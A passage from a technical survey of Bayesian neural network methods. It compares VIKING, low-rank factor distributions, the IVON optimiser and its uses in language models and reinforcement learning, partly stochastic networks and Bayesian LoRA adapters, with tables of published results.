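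### VIKING: one variance for each of two subspaces

Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, build these free directions into the approximation. Let $\hat\theta$ be the mean of all $D$ weights in the network, and let $J$ be a matrix with one row per training example, containing the gradient of that example's log-likelihood at $\hat\theta$. A small change $v$ to the weights with $Jv = 0$ leaves the loss on every training example unchanged, to first order. These changes form a subspace called the kernel, and the directions at right angles to it form the image. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the kernel, the approximate posterior is

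$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta,\; \sigma_{\text{ker}}^2 P + \sigma_{\text{im}}^2 (I - P)\big).$$

Apart from the mean, the family has only two adjustable parameters, but $P$ creates correlations between weights throughout the network, including across layers. In the averaging model with ten weights and ten observations, the family contains the exact posterior, which has a variance of 0.91 in the image and 10 in the kernel. A mean-field Gaussian could only approximate this posterior, with a variance of 5 for every weight.

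To draw a set of weights, the method generates independent noise, projects it onto the kernel, takes the remainder as the image part, scales the two parts and adds them to the mean. The KL term depends on $P$ only through the dimension of the kernel, which the method estimates from the same noise. The projection takes the most computation because it requires solving a system of equations with one unknown per example. Fadel and colleagues solve it approximately with ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method. These iterations use products with $J$, which backpropagation computes, so the method does not need to form $P$.

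Projecting a single draw accurately takes at least one pass through the training data, and the kernel changes whenever the mean does. During training, Fadel and colleagues therefore mix the previous step's noise with fresh noise and project the mixture onto only the current batch's kernel. In their CIFAR-10 runs, half of the noise is new at each step, and that half has been projected for only one batch of 32 images, so the training draws vary in many directions that other images would rule out. On Fashion-MNIST, omitting the fresh noise gave the highest training accuracy but worse test accuracy.

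The size of the kernel depends on the numbers of weights and training examples. The CIFAR-10 network has 272,378 weights and the data set has 50,000 training images, so at least 222,000 directions are free. The MNIST network has 44,426 weights and its data set has 60,000 training images, so the full data set may leave no free directions.

The method also departs from the ordinary ELBO in two ways. It sets the prior's variance equal to $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$ throughout training, so variation in the kernel adds nothing to the KL term. Fadel and colleagues also multiply the KL term by a constant, $10^{-6}$ for CIFAR-10. If their loss is an average over images, the untempered constant would be $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the temperature is 0.05, but the tempering is far stronger if the loss is a sum.

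The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. IVON is a recent mean-field method, and the last-layer Laplace method puts a Gaussian over the final-layer weights of a trained network. All figures except the ensemble's are averages over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 mean confidence | CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | SVHN accuracy | SVHN negative log-likelihood |
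|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable weights | 82.4% | 86.9% | 0.54 | 94.7% | 0.20 |
| IVON | 83.5% | 76.3% | 0.82 | 94.3% | 0.30 |
| SWAG | 86.5% | 91.4% | 0.45 | 94.7% | 0.22 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.4% | 94.4% | 0.41 | 94.6% | 0.20 |
| VIKING | 87.7% | 89.3% | 0.41 | 96.0% | 0.18 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 91.9% | 89.1% | 0.49 | 96.5% | 0.23 |

VIKING beat the mean-field method on both data sets. The CIFAR-10 comparison with the most probable weights is less convincing. Last-layer Laplace usually changes few of a trained network's class predictions, so its accuracy of 89.4 per cent suggests that better ordinary training would have matched or beaten VIKING's 87.7. Some of the calibration errors that Fadel and colleagues report are impossible given the accuracies and confidences beside them. The published error for last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-10 is 0.70, but it could be at most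 0.16. VIKING's published error on MNIST, 0.096, also exceeds its limit of 0.017.

On a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights, trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, VIKING reached 88.7 per cent accuracy and IVON 87.6, a difference within the variation between IVON's runs. VIKING's negative log-likelihood was 0.40 and IVON's was 0.66. VIKING detected unfamiliar images better than IVON in most tests, but it was not always the best method. When trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on handwritten letters, it scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. IVON scored 0.74, and an earlier method that allows variation only in the kernel scored 0.93.

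VIKING also showed more uncertainty away from the data in a one-dimensional regression, while IVON's draws were almost uninformative. For that test, Fadel and colleagues built the kernel from the network's outputs instead of its losses and replaced the network with a linear approximation around the mean. These changes guarantee that kernel directions add no variance at the training points, a guarantee that did not hold for the image classifiers.

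VIKING stores hardly more than an ordinary network but takes longer to train, because each training step needs about ten additional backward passes for its one draw. When Fadel and colleagues gave a sampling method a comparable amount of computation, they equated 50 epochs of VIKING with 300 ordinary ones. They used 20 draws to make predictions. Each new draw requires the training data again, so a user would have to keep either the data or 20 copies of the weights.

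### Distributions on the factors of low-rank weight matrices

Toure and Stephens instead reduce the number of random quantities. If the two random factors in $W = AB^\top$ have $r$ columns each, the rank of $W$ is at most $r$. When $r$ is smaller than both dimensions of $W$, the distribution covers a set of zero volume in the space of all matrices of that size, so they call it singular. They define both the prior and the approximation on the factors to avoid the infinite KL divergence this could cause.

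Even rank 1 is enough for in-between uncertainty in a shallow network. In the example of tent-shaped functions, this required two output weights with a correlation near −1. If $A$ has entries close to 1 and −2, and the single entry $b$ of $B$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the output weights are approximately $b$ and $-2b$, so their correlation is near −1.

How much a low rank restricts the layer depends on the matrix that unrestricted training would find. Toure and Stephens prove that replacing that matrix with its best rank-$r$ approximation raises the expected loss by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\sum_{i>r} \sigma_i^2}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the matrix's $i$-th largest singular value. This bound is small if the singular values fall quickly, as they did in the text model's word-embedding layer, which holds about 70 per cent of the model's weights. A second result bounds the gap between training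 and test error. In the air-quality model, this second bound was informative only up to about rank 11, but the model used ranks 14 and 20.

They evaluated the method on three main tasks. A two-layer network predicted deaths in intensive care from 44 clinical measurements, with newborns as the unfamiliar cases. A small transformer classified film reviews, with news articles as the unfamiliar texts. A recurrent network forecast air pollution in Beijing, with data from Guangzhou as the unfamiliar inputs. The detection scores in the table again run from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect detection.

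| Task and measure | Ordinary network | Mean-field | Product of factors | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, negative log-likelihood | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Intensive care, detecting newborns | – | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 81.2% | 75.2% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Film reviews, negative log-likelihood | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Film reviews, detecting news articles | – | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
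| Air pollution, mean absolute error | 10.79 | 10.55 | 10.63 | 10.45 |
| Air pollution, outcomes within predicted interval | – | 79% | 79% | 31% |
| Air pollution, detecting Guangzhou | – | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The clearest gains over mean-field inference are in accuracy on film reviews and in detecting data from Guangzhou. The differences in detecting newborns and news articles are no larger than the variation between runs. On the two classification tasks, the ordinary network had a better likelihood than either variational method, so most of the improvement on film reviews recovers what mean-field inference had lost.

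Toure and Stephens also compared their method with SWAG, which uses a low-rank covariance. On the film-review transformer, the two had nearly the same accuracy, but SWAG stored 208 million numbers, about 21 per weight, while the product of factors stored 1.5 million. On the intensive-care data, SWAG had the better likelihood, at 0.36, but detected newborns less well, with a score of 0.63.

The savings in time were much smaller than those in storage. The film-review transformer trained in 8.2 minutes with factors, compared with 23.1 minutes for mean-field inference and 64.7 for the ensemble. In a controlled benchmark with a fixed number of steps, however, an epoch took 5.9 seconds with factors and 6.5 with mean-field inference. Peak memory was 358 megabytes with factors and 721 with mean-field inference. Storing a thirteenth as many numbers halved the memory but shortened each epoch by only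 9 per cent. The smaller networks for intensive care and air pollution trained hardly any faster with factors.

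## Training large models with independent weights

An alternative to adding correlations is to keep the independent Gaussians and train them differently. Farquhar's thesis had attributed the poor results of mean-field inference more to noisy optimisation than to independence. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) tested a similar view with the Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON) optimiser. They used it to train a language model with 773 million weights from scratch, with computing requirements close to those of Adam, the standard optimiser for such models.

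### Natural gradients

Bayes by Backprop moves each mean and each standard deviation in proportion to its gradient, but how much a given change in a mean alters the distribution depends on the width of the Gaussian. Moving the mean by 0.1 gives a KL divergence between the old and new distributions of 0.005 nats if the standard deviation is 1, and 50 nats if it is 0.01. A learning rate small enough for weights with narrow Gaussians is therefore very slow for weights with wide ones.

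Natural-gradient variational inference measures the size of a step by this KL divergence. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the distribution changes as its parameters change. For the mean of a Gaussian, this amounts to multiplying the gradient by the variance. If $L(w)$ is the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior, a step of size $\rho$ for an independent Gaussian is

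$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \leftarrow \frac{1-\rho}{\sigma^2} + \rho\, \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}\right], \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \rho\,\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right].$$

The inverse variance is a running average of the curvature, and the mean takes a Newton-like step. In the averaging model with ten weights and ten observations, the curvature is 0.2 for every weight, so a single step with $\rho = 1$ sets each variance to 5, the mean-field optimum. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (Khan, 2025) shows that with a full covariance matrix, one such step gives the exact posterior of a linear model with Gaussian noise. Khan also argues that every variational method must eventually solve the same equation, so methods that don't use the geometry should take longer to solve it. Natural gradients do not change which distribution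 maximises the ELBO, so the theorems about wide networks reverting to the prior at that optimum still apply.

Exact second derivatives take too much computation in a large network. VOGN, which Kazuki Osawa and colleagues applied to ImageNet in 2019, replaces them with the average of the squared gradients of individual examples. Deep-learning software normally returns only the average gradient of a batch, and squaring that average is a poor substitute. Two examples with gradients of 3 and −3 have a mean square of 9, but the square of their mean is 0. Computing the gradients separately is slow. In a test by Shen and colleagues on a small image classifier, VOGN took 0.68 hours and Adam took 0.38.

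### One step of IVON

IVON estimates the curvature from the noise it has already added to the weights. For each weight it stores a mean $m$, an average gradient $g$ and a curvature $h$. The user chooses an effective sample size $\lambda$ (normally the number of training examples $N$), a weight decay $\delta$ and an initial curvature $h_0$. The prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/(\lambda\delta)$. One training step runs as follows.

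  1. Draw standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ for every weight and set $\theta = m + \sigma\epsilon$.
  2. Run the network with weights $\theta$ on a batch and backpropagate once, to get the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss.
  3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,\epsilon/\sigma$.
  4. Update the average gradient, $g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat g$, and correct it for having started at zero, which gives $\bar g$.
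  5. Update the curvature, $h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat h + \tfrac12 (1-\beta_2)^2 (h-\hat h)^2/(h+\delta)$.
  6. Update the mean, $m \leftarrow m - \alpha(\bar g + \delta m)/(h+\delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
  7. Read off the new standard deviation, $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$.

To see why the third step works, suppose the loss has slope $a$ at the mean and constant curvature $c$. The gradient at the noisy weight is $a + c\sigma\epsilon$, so $\hat h = a\epsilon/\sigma + c\epsilon^2$. Over many draws of $\epsilon$, the first term averages to zero and the second to $c$.

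A single estimate is very noisy. In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, $\sigma$ starts at 0.0063. At that value, a slope of 0.1, a true curvature of 0.5 and a noise draw of −1.2 give an estimate of −18. They therefore set $\beta_2$ to 0.99999, so that this draw lowers $h$ only from 0.5 to 0.4998. The last term in the fifth step keeps the variance positive, because it prevents $h + \delta$ from falling by more than half in one step, however negative the estimate is.

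Adam stores two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. IVON stores $h$ in place of the second and computes the variance from it, so the variance takes no additional memory. Both methods need one forward and one backward pass per training step, and IVON adds only a noise draw and a few multiplications per weight. When training runs on several processors, each can use its own noise draw, which makes the averaged gradient less noisy.

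### GPT-2 and ImageNet

Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 49.2 billion tokens of web text. They compared IVON with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better.

| Weights | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity | AdamW hours | IVON hours |
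|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 37.5 | 44.7 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | – | – |

No one had trained language models of this size from scratch with a variational method before. IVON's gain over AdamW on the largest model is about 0.03 nats per token. IVON took 23 per cent longer than AdamW to train the smallest model and 19 per cent longer to train the middle one. Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the sampling and to unoptimised code. They tuned IVON on a smaller model but took AdamW's settings from earlier work, so tuning may explain part of the difference in perplexity.

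The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 with 26 million weights, which took about 30 hours to train with each method. The network did not use batch normalisation, a common component that works poorly with IVON. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is usually a stronger baseline than AdamW for image classifiers.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.02 | 0.066 |
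| SGD | 76.6% | 0.92 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.88 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.87 | 0.022 |

A smaller experiment more directly supports the view that training was at fault. Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with both IVON and Bayes by Backprop, using the same variational family and starting distribution and no tempering. IVON reached an accuracy of 92.7 per cent with a calibration error of 0.008, compared with 91.1 per cent and 0.053 for Bayes by Backprop.

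### How the settings change the objective

With $\lambda = N$, IVON's objective is the negative ELBO. Raising $\lambda$ above $N$ with $\delta$ fixed gives the data more weight and narrows the prior by the same factor. This produces a cold posterior with temperature $T = N/\lambda$ rather than tempering only the likelihood. Shen and colleagues used $\lambda = N$ for the image classifiers, so those were not tempered in this way. They do not report $\lambda$ for GPT-2, where $N$ could be the number of tokens or the number of passages.

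The starting curvature $h_0$ affects the result, although it should not if training reaches the optimum. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 had 9.9 per cent accuracy (chance level) with $h_0 = 0.001$, 86.7 per cent with 0.01, 92.7 per cent with 0.5 and 92.3 per cent with 5.

This is probably because $h$ changes so slowly. With $\beta_2 = 0.99999$, 14 per cent of the starting value remains in $h$ after the 200,000 steps of a CIFAR-10 run, and 37 per cent after the 100,000 steps of the GPT-2 runs. If the estimated curvature of some weight averaged zero on CIFAR-10, the ELBO would favour the prior's standard deviation of 0.32 for that weight, but starting from $h_0 = 0.5$, the standard deviation would reach only about 0.017 by the end of the run.

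A weight with a standard deviation of 0.017 adds 2.4 nats to the KL divergence from the prior. Any positive average curvature makes the distribution narrower still, so the network's 272,000 weights add roughly 650,000 nats or more, unless many of them have negative curvature on average. Perfect predictions on all 50,000 training images would gain only 115,000 nats over guessing evenly among the ten classes. By this calculation, the trained distribution has a much lower ELBO than one that ignores the images.

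IVON's success therefore does not contradict the results on over-pruning and reversion to the prior, which concern distributions with a high ELBO. At these settings, the slow curvature update keeps the noise small, much as tempering would, even though the nominal temperature is 1. The mean-field family contains distributions that predict well in large networks, but training does not seem to find them by maximising the ELBO.

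### Fine-tuning, audio questions and reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, a language model with 440 million weights, on eight language-understanding tasks. The average score was 90.7 with AdamW and 91.1 with the mean weights from IVON. The model's developers had published AdamW results averaging 91.4, which the team could not reproduce. Shen and colleagues sometimes raised $\lambda$ above $N$ when fine-tuning on very small data sets.

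In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which accepts sound as well as text, to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. Both optimisers adjusted only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights. The table gives averages over all questions and ten runs. The last column is the share of questions the model can answer with an error rate of at most 5 per cent if it skips those where its confidence is lowest.

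| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Answered at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 80.5% | 0.87 | 0.157 | 41.8% |
| IVON, mean weights only | 81.0% | 0.67 | 0.112 | 56.2% |
| IVON, average of 8 draws | 81.0% | 0.61 | 0.095 | 58.4% |

Calibration improved substantially, but the training differed greatly from ordinary variational inference. Chen set $\lambda$ to 10 million for about 8,100 training questions, as if each question had appeared more than 1,200 times. The weight decay was zero, which makes the prior infinitely wide, so the KL term is not finite. Widening the noise moderately at prediction time improved calibration further but slightly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the cooling had gone too far for the best calibration.

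In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, a language model writes several answers to a problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) made the answers more varied by drawing new weights from IVON's distribution. Its best version, C3PO, divides 16 answers among four draws of the weights. Daheim and Gurevych also worked on IVON.

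| Model and test | GRPO with AdamW | C3PO with IVON |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, six mathematics benchmarks | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, six mathematics benchmarks | 45.4% | 46.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B, LiveCodeBench programming problems | 13.8% | 15.2% |

The standard errors of the mathematics averages are 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the gain for Olmo 3 is modest, though it held up over three training runs. C3PO took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO. Its results also depended heavily on $\lambda$. Olmo 3 scored 44.0 per cent with $\lambda = 10^9$ but 41.4 per cent with $\lambda = 10^{10}$, which is lower than its score with GRPO. With $\lambda = 10^8$, training collapsed and the score was zero.

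*Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (Mohan and Scaife, 2025) applied IVON to telescope images, with only 584 training examples. The best of the four values of $\lambda$ tested was $10N$. The table shows how strongly each experiment cooled the posterior, with each mathematics problem counted as one example.

| Experiment | Training examples $N$ | $\lambda$ | Temperature $N/\lambda$ |
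|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1.28 million | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Radio galaxies | 584 | 5,840 | 0.1 |
| Audio questions | 8,100 | $10^7$ | 0.0008 |
| Mathematics, Olmo 3 | 17,000 | $10^9$ | 0.00002 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math | 17,000 | $10^{10}$ | 0.000002 |

In the last two rows, the temperature $\lambda$ controls how much the model explores. It has little Bayesian meaning there because the GRPO loss is not a negative log-likelihood.

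### A small network on which IVON diverged

The most serious reported failure of IVON comes from Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026), who developed a rival method in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*. DMA fits independent Gaussians without gradient descent, by passing messages through the network once forwards and once backwards for each example. They compared the two methods on a one-dimensional regression problem with 200 observations and a network of 83 weights. They tuned IVON's learning rate, $\beta_2$ and weight decay on one data set, then applied the best settings to 20 others drawn in the same way. IVON diverged on 14 of the 20. On the remaining six, its median negative log-likelihood outside the training range was 2.11. DMA never diverged, and its median over all 20 was 0.79.

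Both methods use independent Gaussians, so the failure lies in IVON's training rather than the variational family. However, the largest $\beta_2$ in the search was 0.9999, which Shen and colleagues warn can make training unstable. Herbrich and colleagues also describe IVON as estimating curvature by averaging squared gradients, as some of its predecessors do. If their code did the same, they did not test IVON as published. On the data set used for the search, a longer IVON run predicted better than DMA outside the training range, with a negative log-likelihood of −0.40 compared with 0.54.

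The comparison still shows that IVON's settings do not transfer automatically to small problems. Each run had only 500 steps, one per pass through the data. At the recommended $\beta_2$ of 0.99999, the curvature would have kept 99.5 per cent of its starting value, so the variances would have depended almost entirely on the choice of $h_0$.

### Weight noise and closeness to the exact posterior

Noise in the weights can improve a network even if its distribution looks nothing like the posterior. For small noise, the expected loss is approximately

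$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(m + \sigma\epsilon)] \approx \ell(m) + \tfrac12 \sum_i c_i \sigma_i^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the curvature along weight $i$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a curvature of 1 adds 0.005 to the loss and a curvature of 100 adds 0.5. Training with noise therefore favours flat regions of the loss, which often generalise better. Shen and colleagues suspect that this accounts for part of their improvement.

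Comparing the mean weights with the average over draws helps separate this effect from the benefit of Bayesian averaging. On ImageNet, the mean weights alone gave about four fifths of IVON's accuracy gain over SGD. On the audio questions, they gave nearly three quarters of the improvement in calibration over AdamW. Averaging mattered more for the calibration of some image classifiers. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 0.113 with SGD, 0.152 with IVON's mean weights and 0.021 with the average over draws.

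That last result shows that the fitted distribution is useful, but not that it is close to the posterior. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout, which only switches units on and off, had the same calibration error as IVON, 0.008. Two such different distributions cannot both be close to the same posterior.

In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested whether the learned variances mattered by replacing the learned curvature with fixed, equal noise of the same overall size. C3PO then did worse than GRPO. Yet the noise IVON had learned during the preceding fine-tuning was already almost equal across weights, with fewer than 8 per cent of the curvature values differing from $h_0$ by more than a tenth. Starting from these values instead of a constant made no difference. The curvature also sets the size of each weight's update in IVON, so fixing it may have changed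 the updates as well as the noise. The experiment measures how useful the noise is for exploration and does not compare it with a reference posterior.

In their radio-galaxy study, Mohan and Scaife compared IVON with HMC, which took seven days to run where IVON took 25 minutes. IVON had an error rate of 3.1 per cent and HMC 4.2 per cent, a difference of about one image in a test set of 104. IVON's uncertainties were also better calibrated, with an error of 8.4 against 14.8 on the measure they used. But HMC could detect that images of radio galaxies from a different telescope were unlike the training data, which IVON could not do reliably. If HMC sampled the posterior accurately, IVON's better calibration reflects a departure from the posterior, as one would expect at a temperature of 0.1.

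A competition at NeurIPS 2021 scored methods on how closely their predictions matched those of HMC, which the organisers had run on hundreds of specialised processors. The winner was an ensemble of networks trained with an early version of IVON. Shen and colleagues later repeated the test with an ensemble trained with the published version. Its predictions agreed with HMC's in 78.2 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.8 per cent for an ensemble of SWAG approximations and 77.3 per cent for another ensemble method. On small regression problems, its Wasserstein distance from the HMC predictions was 0.075, compared with 0.166 and 0.116 for the other two.

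This is the best evidence that IVON can approximate a posterior's predictions, and the advantage is clear on the regression problems. However, the evidence is for a mixture of several Gaussians rather than a single mean-field Gaussian, and on CIFAR-10 the ensembles trained without variational inference came almost as close.

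## Putting distributions on only some of the weights

A large network can keep all its weights and make only a few of them random. The rest take single values from ordinary training, so they add no noise to the predictions. The memory this saves can be used to store correlations among the random weights.

The averaging model shows what this approach can gain and lose. With ten weights and ten observations, the output has a standard deviation of 0.30 under the exact posterior and 0.71 under the best mean-field fit. If we fix nine of the weights at their posterior means and multiply the prior variance of the tenth by ten, the output's prior variance stays at 1 and its posterior standard deviation is 0.30, the correct value. But a prediction that depends on the difference between two of the fixed weights now has a variance of zero, when it should be 20.

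### What a few random weights can represent

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022), Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues combine two known results to prove that a network can represent almost any continuous predictive distribution with only as many random biases as it has outputs.

  1. For any distribution of an output $y$ given an input $x$, some function $\tilde f(\eta, x)$ turns independent Gaussian noise $\eta$ into draws from that distribution. For a Gaussian with mean $g(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$, the function is $g(x) + s(x)\eta$. For two equal peaks near −1 and 1, $\tanh(20\eta)$ works, since 92 per cent of its draws fall within 0.04 of −1 or 1.
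  2. A wide enough network with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. If it receives both $\eta$ and $x$, it can therefore approximate $\tilde f$.

The theorem requires $\tilde f$ to be continuous, which excludes distributions with a true gap, although a steep function can approximate one. The noise must enter before the last layer, and enough noise-free units must carry the input past that point intact. If every weight in a layer is random, the noise can destroy information about the input, so the theorem does not cover the standard Bayesian network. Earlier constructions for deep mean-field networks avoided this problem by making most variances tiny. Sharma and colleagues regard those results as indirect support for partly random networks.

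Like those constructions, the theorem guarantees a match to the distribution at each input separately and does not show what training will produce. A network can reproduce the spread of the observed outputs without becoming more uncertain where there are no observations.

For classification, the theorem gives no reason to prefer any particular set of random weights, because a network with no random weights can already output any class probabilities.

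### Random weights in the last layer

The most common choice is to make only the last layer random. The layers below turn the input into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the output is a weighted sum of them. For regression with fixed features, this is the linear model from earlier, so the posterior has an exact formula. But the output is always Gaussian, so these networks do not meet the theorem's conditions.

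Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train the features and the last-layer posterior together. If the last-layer weights have mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the expected log-likelihood of one observation is

$$\log \mathcal{N}(y \mid \bar w^\top \phi, \sigma^2) - \frac{\phi^\top S \phi}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This formula needs no random draws, so training and prediction each take one pass through the network. For classification, Harrison and colleagues use a bound that is looser than the ELBO but also avoids sampling. The user can instead fit the last layer to a network that has already been trained, or give the features a variational distribution too. Harrison and colleagues report better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs than their baselines.

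With 1,000 features and a single output, the covariance takes only 2 megabytes. A classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes needs 8.4 gigabytes if each class has its own full covariance, even if correlations between classes are ignored. The experiments in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, use full covariances on CIFAR-10 but only variances on ImageNet. A large classifier may therefore still require a choice between correlations and size, even within the last layer.

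*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) criticises these networks for leaving out uncertainty in the nonlinear layers, and for Gaussian outputs that cannot be skewed or have heavy tails. It adds that the classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features. This last criticism does not apply to Harrison and colleagues' second classifier, which models the features of each class with a Gaussian distribution and has curved boundaries. But if the fixed layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a training input, every version makes the same prediction for both, with the same uncertainty.

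Despite these limits, a network with a random last layer can do better than a fully random one. Sharma and colleagues trained networks on about 1,000 one-dimensional observations, using independent Gaussians for the random weights. The networks had two hidden layers, so the theorem on shallow networks does not apply. The fully random network showed little in-between uncertainty, while the one in which only the output layer was random showed far more, with 1/200 as many random weights.

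### Subnetworks and rank-one multipliers

In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020) train the network normally, select individual weights from anywhere in it, and use Laplace's method to fit a full-covariance Gaussian to those weights. For a subnetwork of $S$ weights, memory grows with $S^2$ and computation with $S^3$. The covariance for 10,000 weights takes 200 megabytes. Their subnetworks contained less than 1 per cent of the weights, and they report better results than ensembles and than simpler approximations over all the weights.

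Ideally, the subset would give predictions as close as possible to those of the full posterior. Daxberger and colleagues could not compute this closeness, so they minimise the Wasserstein distance between the full posterior over the weights and the subset's approximation to it. The KL divergence is undefined here because the fixed weights have no variance. To make the selection tractable, they treat the weights as independent when choosing the subset. The squared distance is then the sum of the variances of the weights left out, so the best subset consists of the weights with the largest variances, as *Laplace Redux* (2021) also explains.

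A weight can have a large variance but little effect on predictions. For example, the incoming weights of a switched-off hidden unit keep the full prior variance, so a rule that selects the weights with the largest variance picks them among the first. Sharma and colleagues found that a subnetwork selected by variance had a worse test likelihood on CIFAR-10 than a network with distributions on only the weights of the input and output layers, even though the subnetwork had a full covariance and the two layers had a simpler one.

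Another option is to put a distribution over positions along a few directions in weight space, rather than over individual weights. *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) uses the directions in which the weights moved most during training, and reports that this often works better than inference over all the weights.

Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, multiply each fixed weight by one random number for its row and one for its column. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights then has only 2,000 random numbers. Because there are so few, they can give the multipliers a mixture of several distributions, to capture separate modes, without using much more memory. A mixture of ten adds 0.4 per cent to the memory for a ResNet-50. In 2020 these networks had the best published results on several image and medical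 benchmarks.

### Low-rank adapters for language models

Many users adapt an existing large language model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to give $W_0 + BA$. The Singular Bayesian Neural Networks of Toure and Stephens also use a product of thin matrices, but as the whole weight matrix.

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of rank 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows. Together they have $2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$ weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. A full covariance over the adapter's weights has about 2.1 billion distinct entries, which take 8.6 gigabytes at 32 bits, while one over the weights in $W_0$ would take 563 terabytes. A model with 32 layers and two adapted matrices in each would still need about 550 gigabytes, even without correlations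 between adapters, so a full covariance remains impractical.

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) puts independent Gaussians on $A$ only. Adapters normally start with $B$ at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. If $B$ were random too, the pretrained behaviour would hold only on average, and individual draws would fluctuate widely.

  1. Set $B$ to zero, give $A$ random means $M$, and give it small standard deviations $G^2$, where $G$ is a matrix of adjustable numbers squared entry by entry.
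  2. For each batch, draw one matrix of Gaussian noise $E$ and use Flipout to vary its signs between examples.
  3. Compute $A = M + G^2 \circ E$ and run the model with weights $W_0 + BA$.
  4. Add the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers to a weighted KL divergence between the distribution of $A$ and a Gaussian prior.
  5. Backpropagate, then update $M$, $G$ and $B$.
  6. To answer a new question, average the predicted probabilities over ten draws of $A$.

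Squaring $G$ speeds up training because the standard deviations start near zero. At $G = 0.05$, the part of the KL term that widens the distribution has a slope of −40 with respect to $G$. With the conversion that Bayes by Backprop uses, the corresponding slope is about −1.

The independent entries of $A$ produce correlated weights in the full matrix. Weights in the same column depend on the same eight random numbers, with covariance

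$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{lj}) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} B_{ik} B_{lk}\, G_{kj}^4 ,$$

while weights in different columns remain independent.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on six sets of common-sense questions. The table gives their results for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, most with four possible answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
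|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.1% | 0.290 | 2.85 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 66.2% | 0.292 | 2.46 |
| Bayes by Backprop on $A$ | 68.1% | 0.262 | 2.23 |
| Laplace's method on the adapter | 66.8% | 0.163 | 1.03 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 70.8% | 0.206 | 1.19 |
| BLoB, average of 10 draws | 68.8% | 0.096 | 0.78 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had a worse negative log-likelihood than the 1.39 from guessing evenly among four answers, because it was so confident when wrong. BLoB corrected most of this overconfidence. Bayes by Backprop uses the same variational family but improved much less, so the difference between the two came from training.

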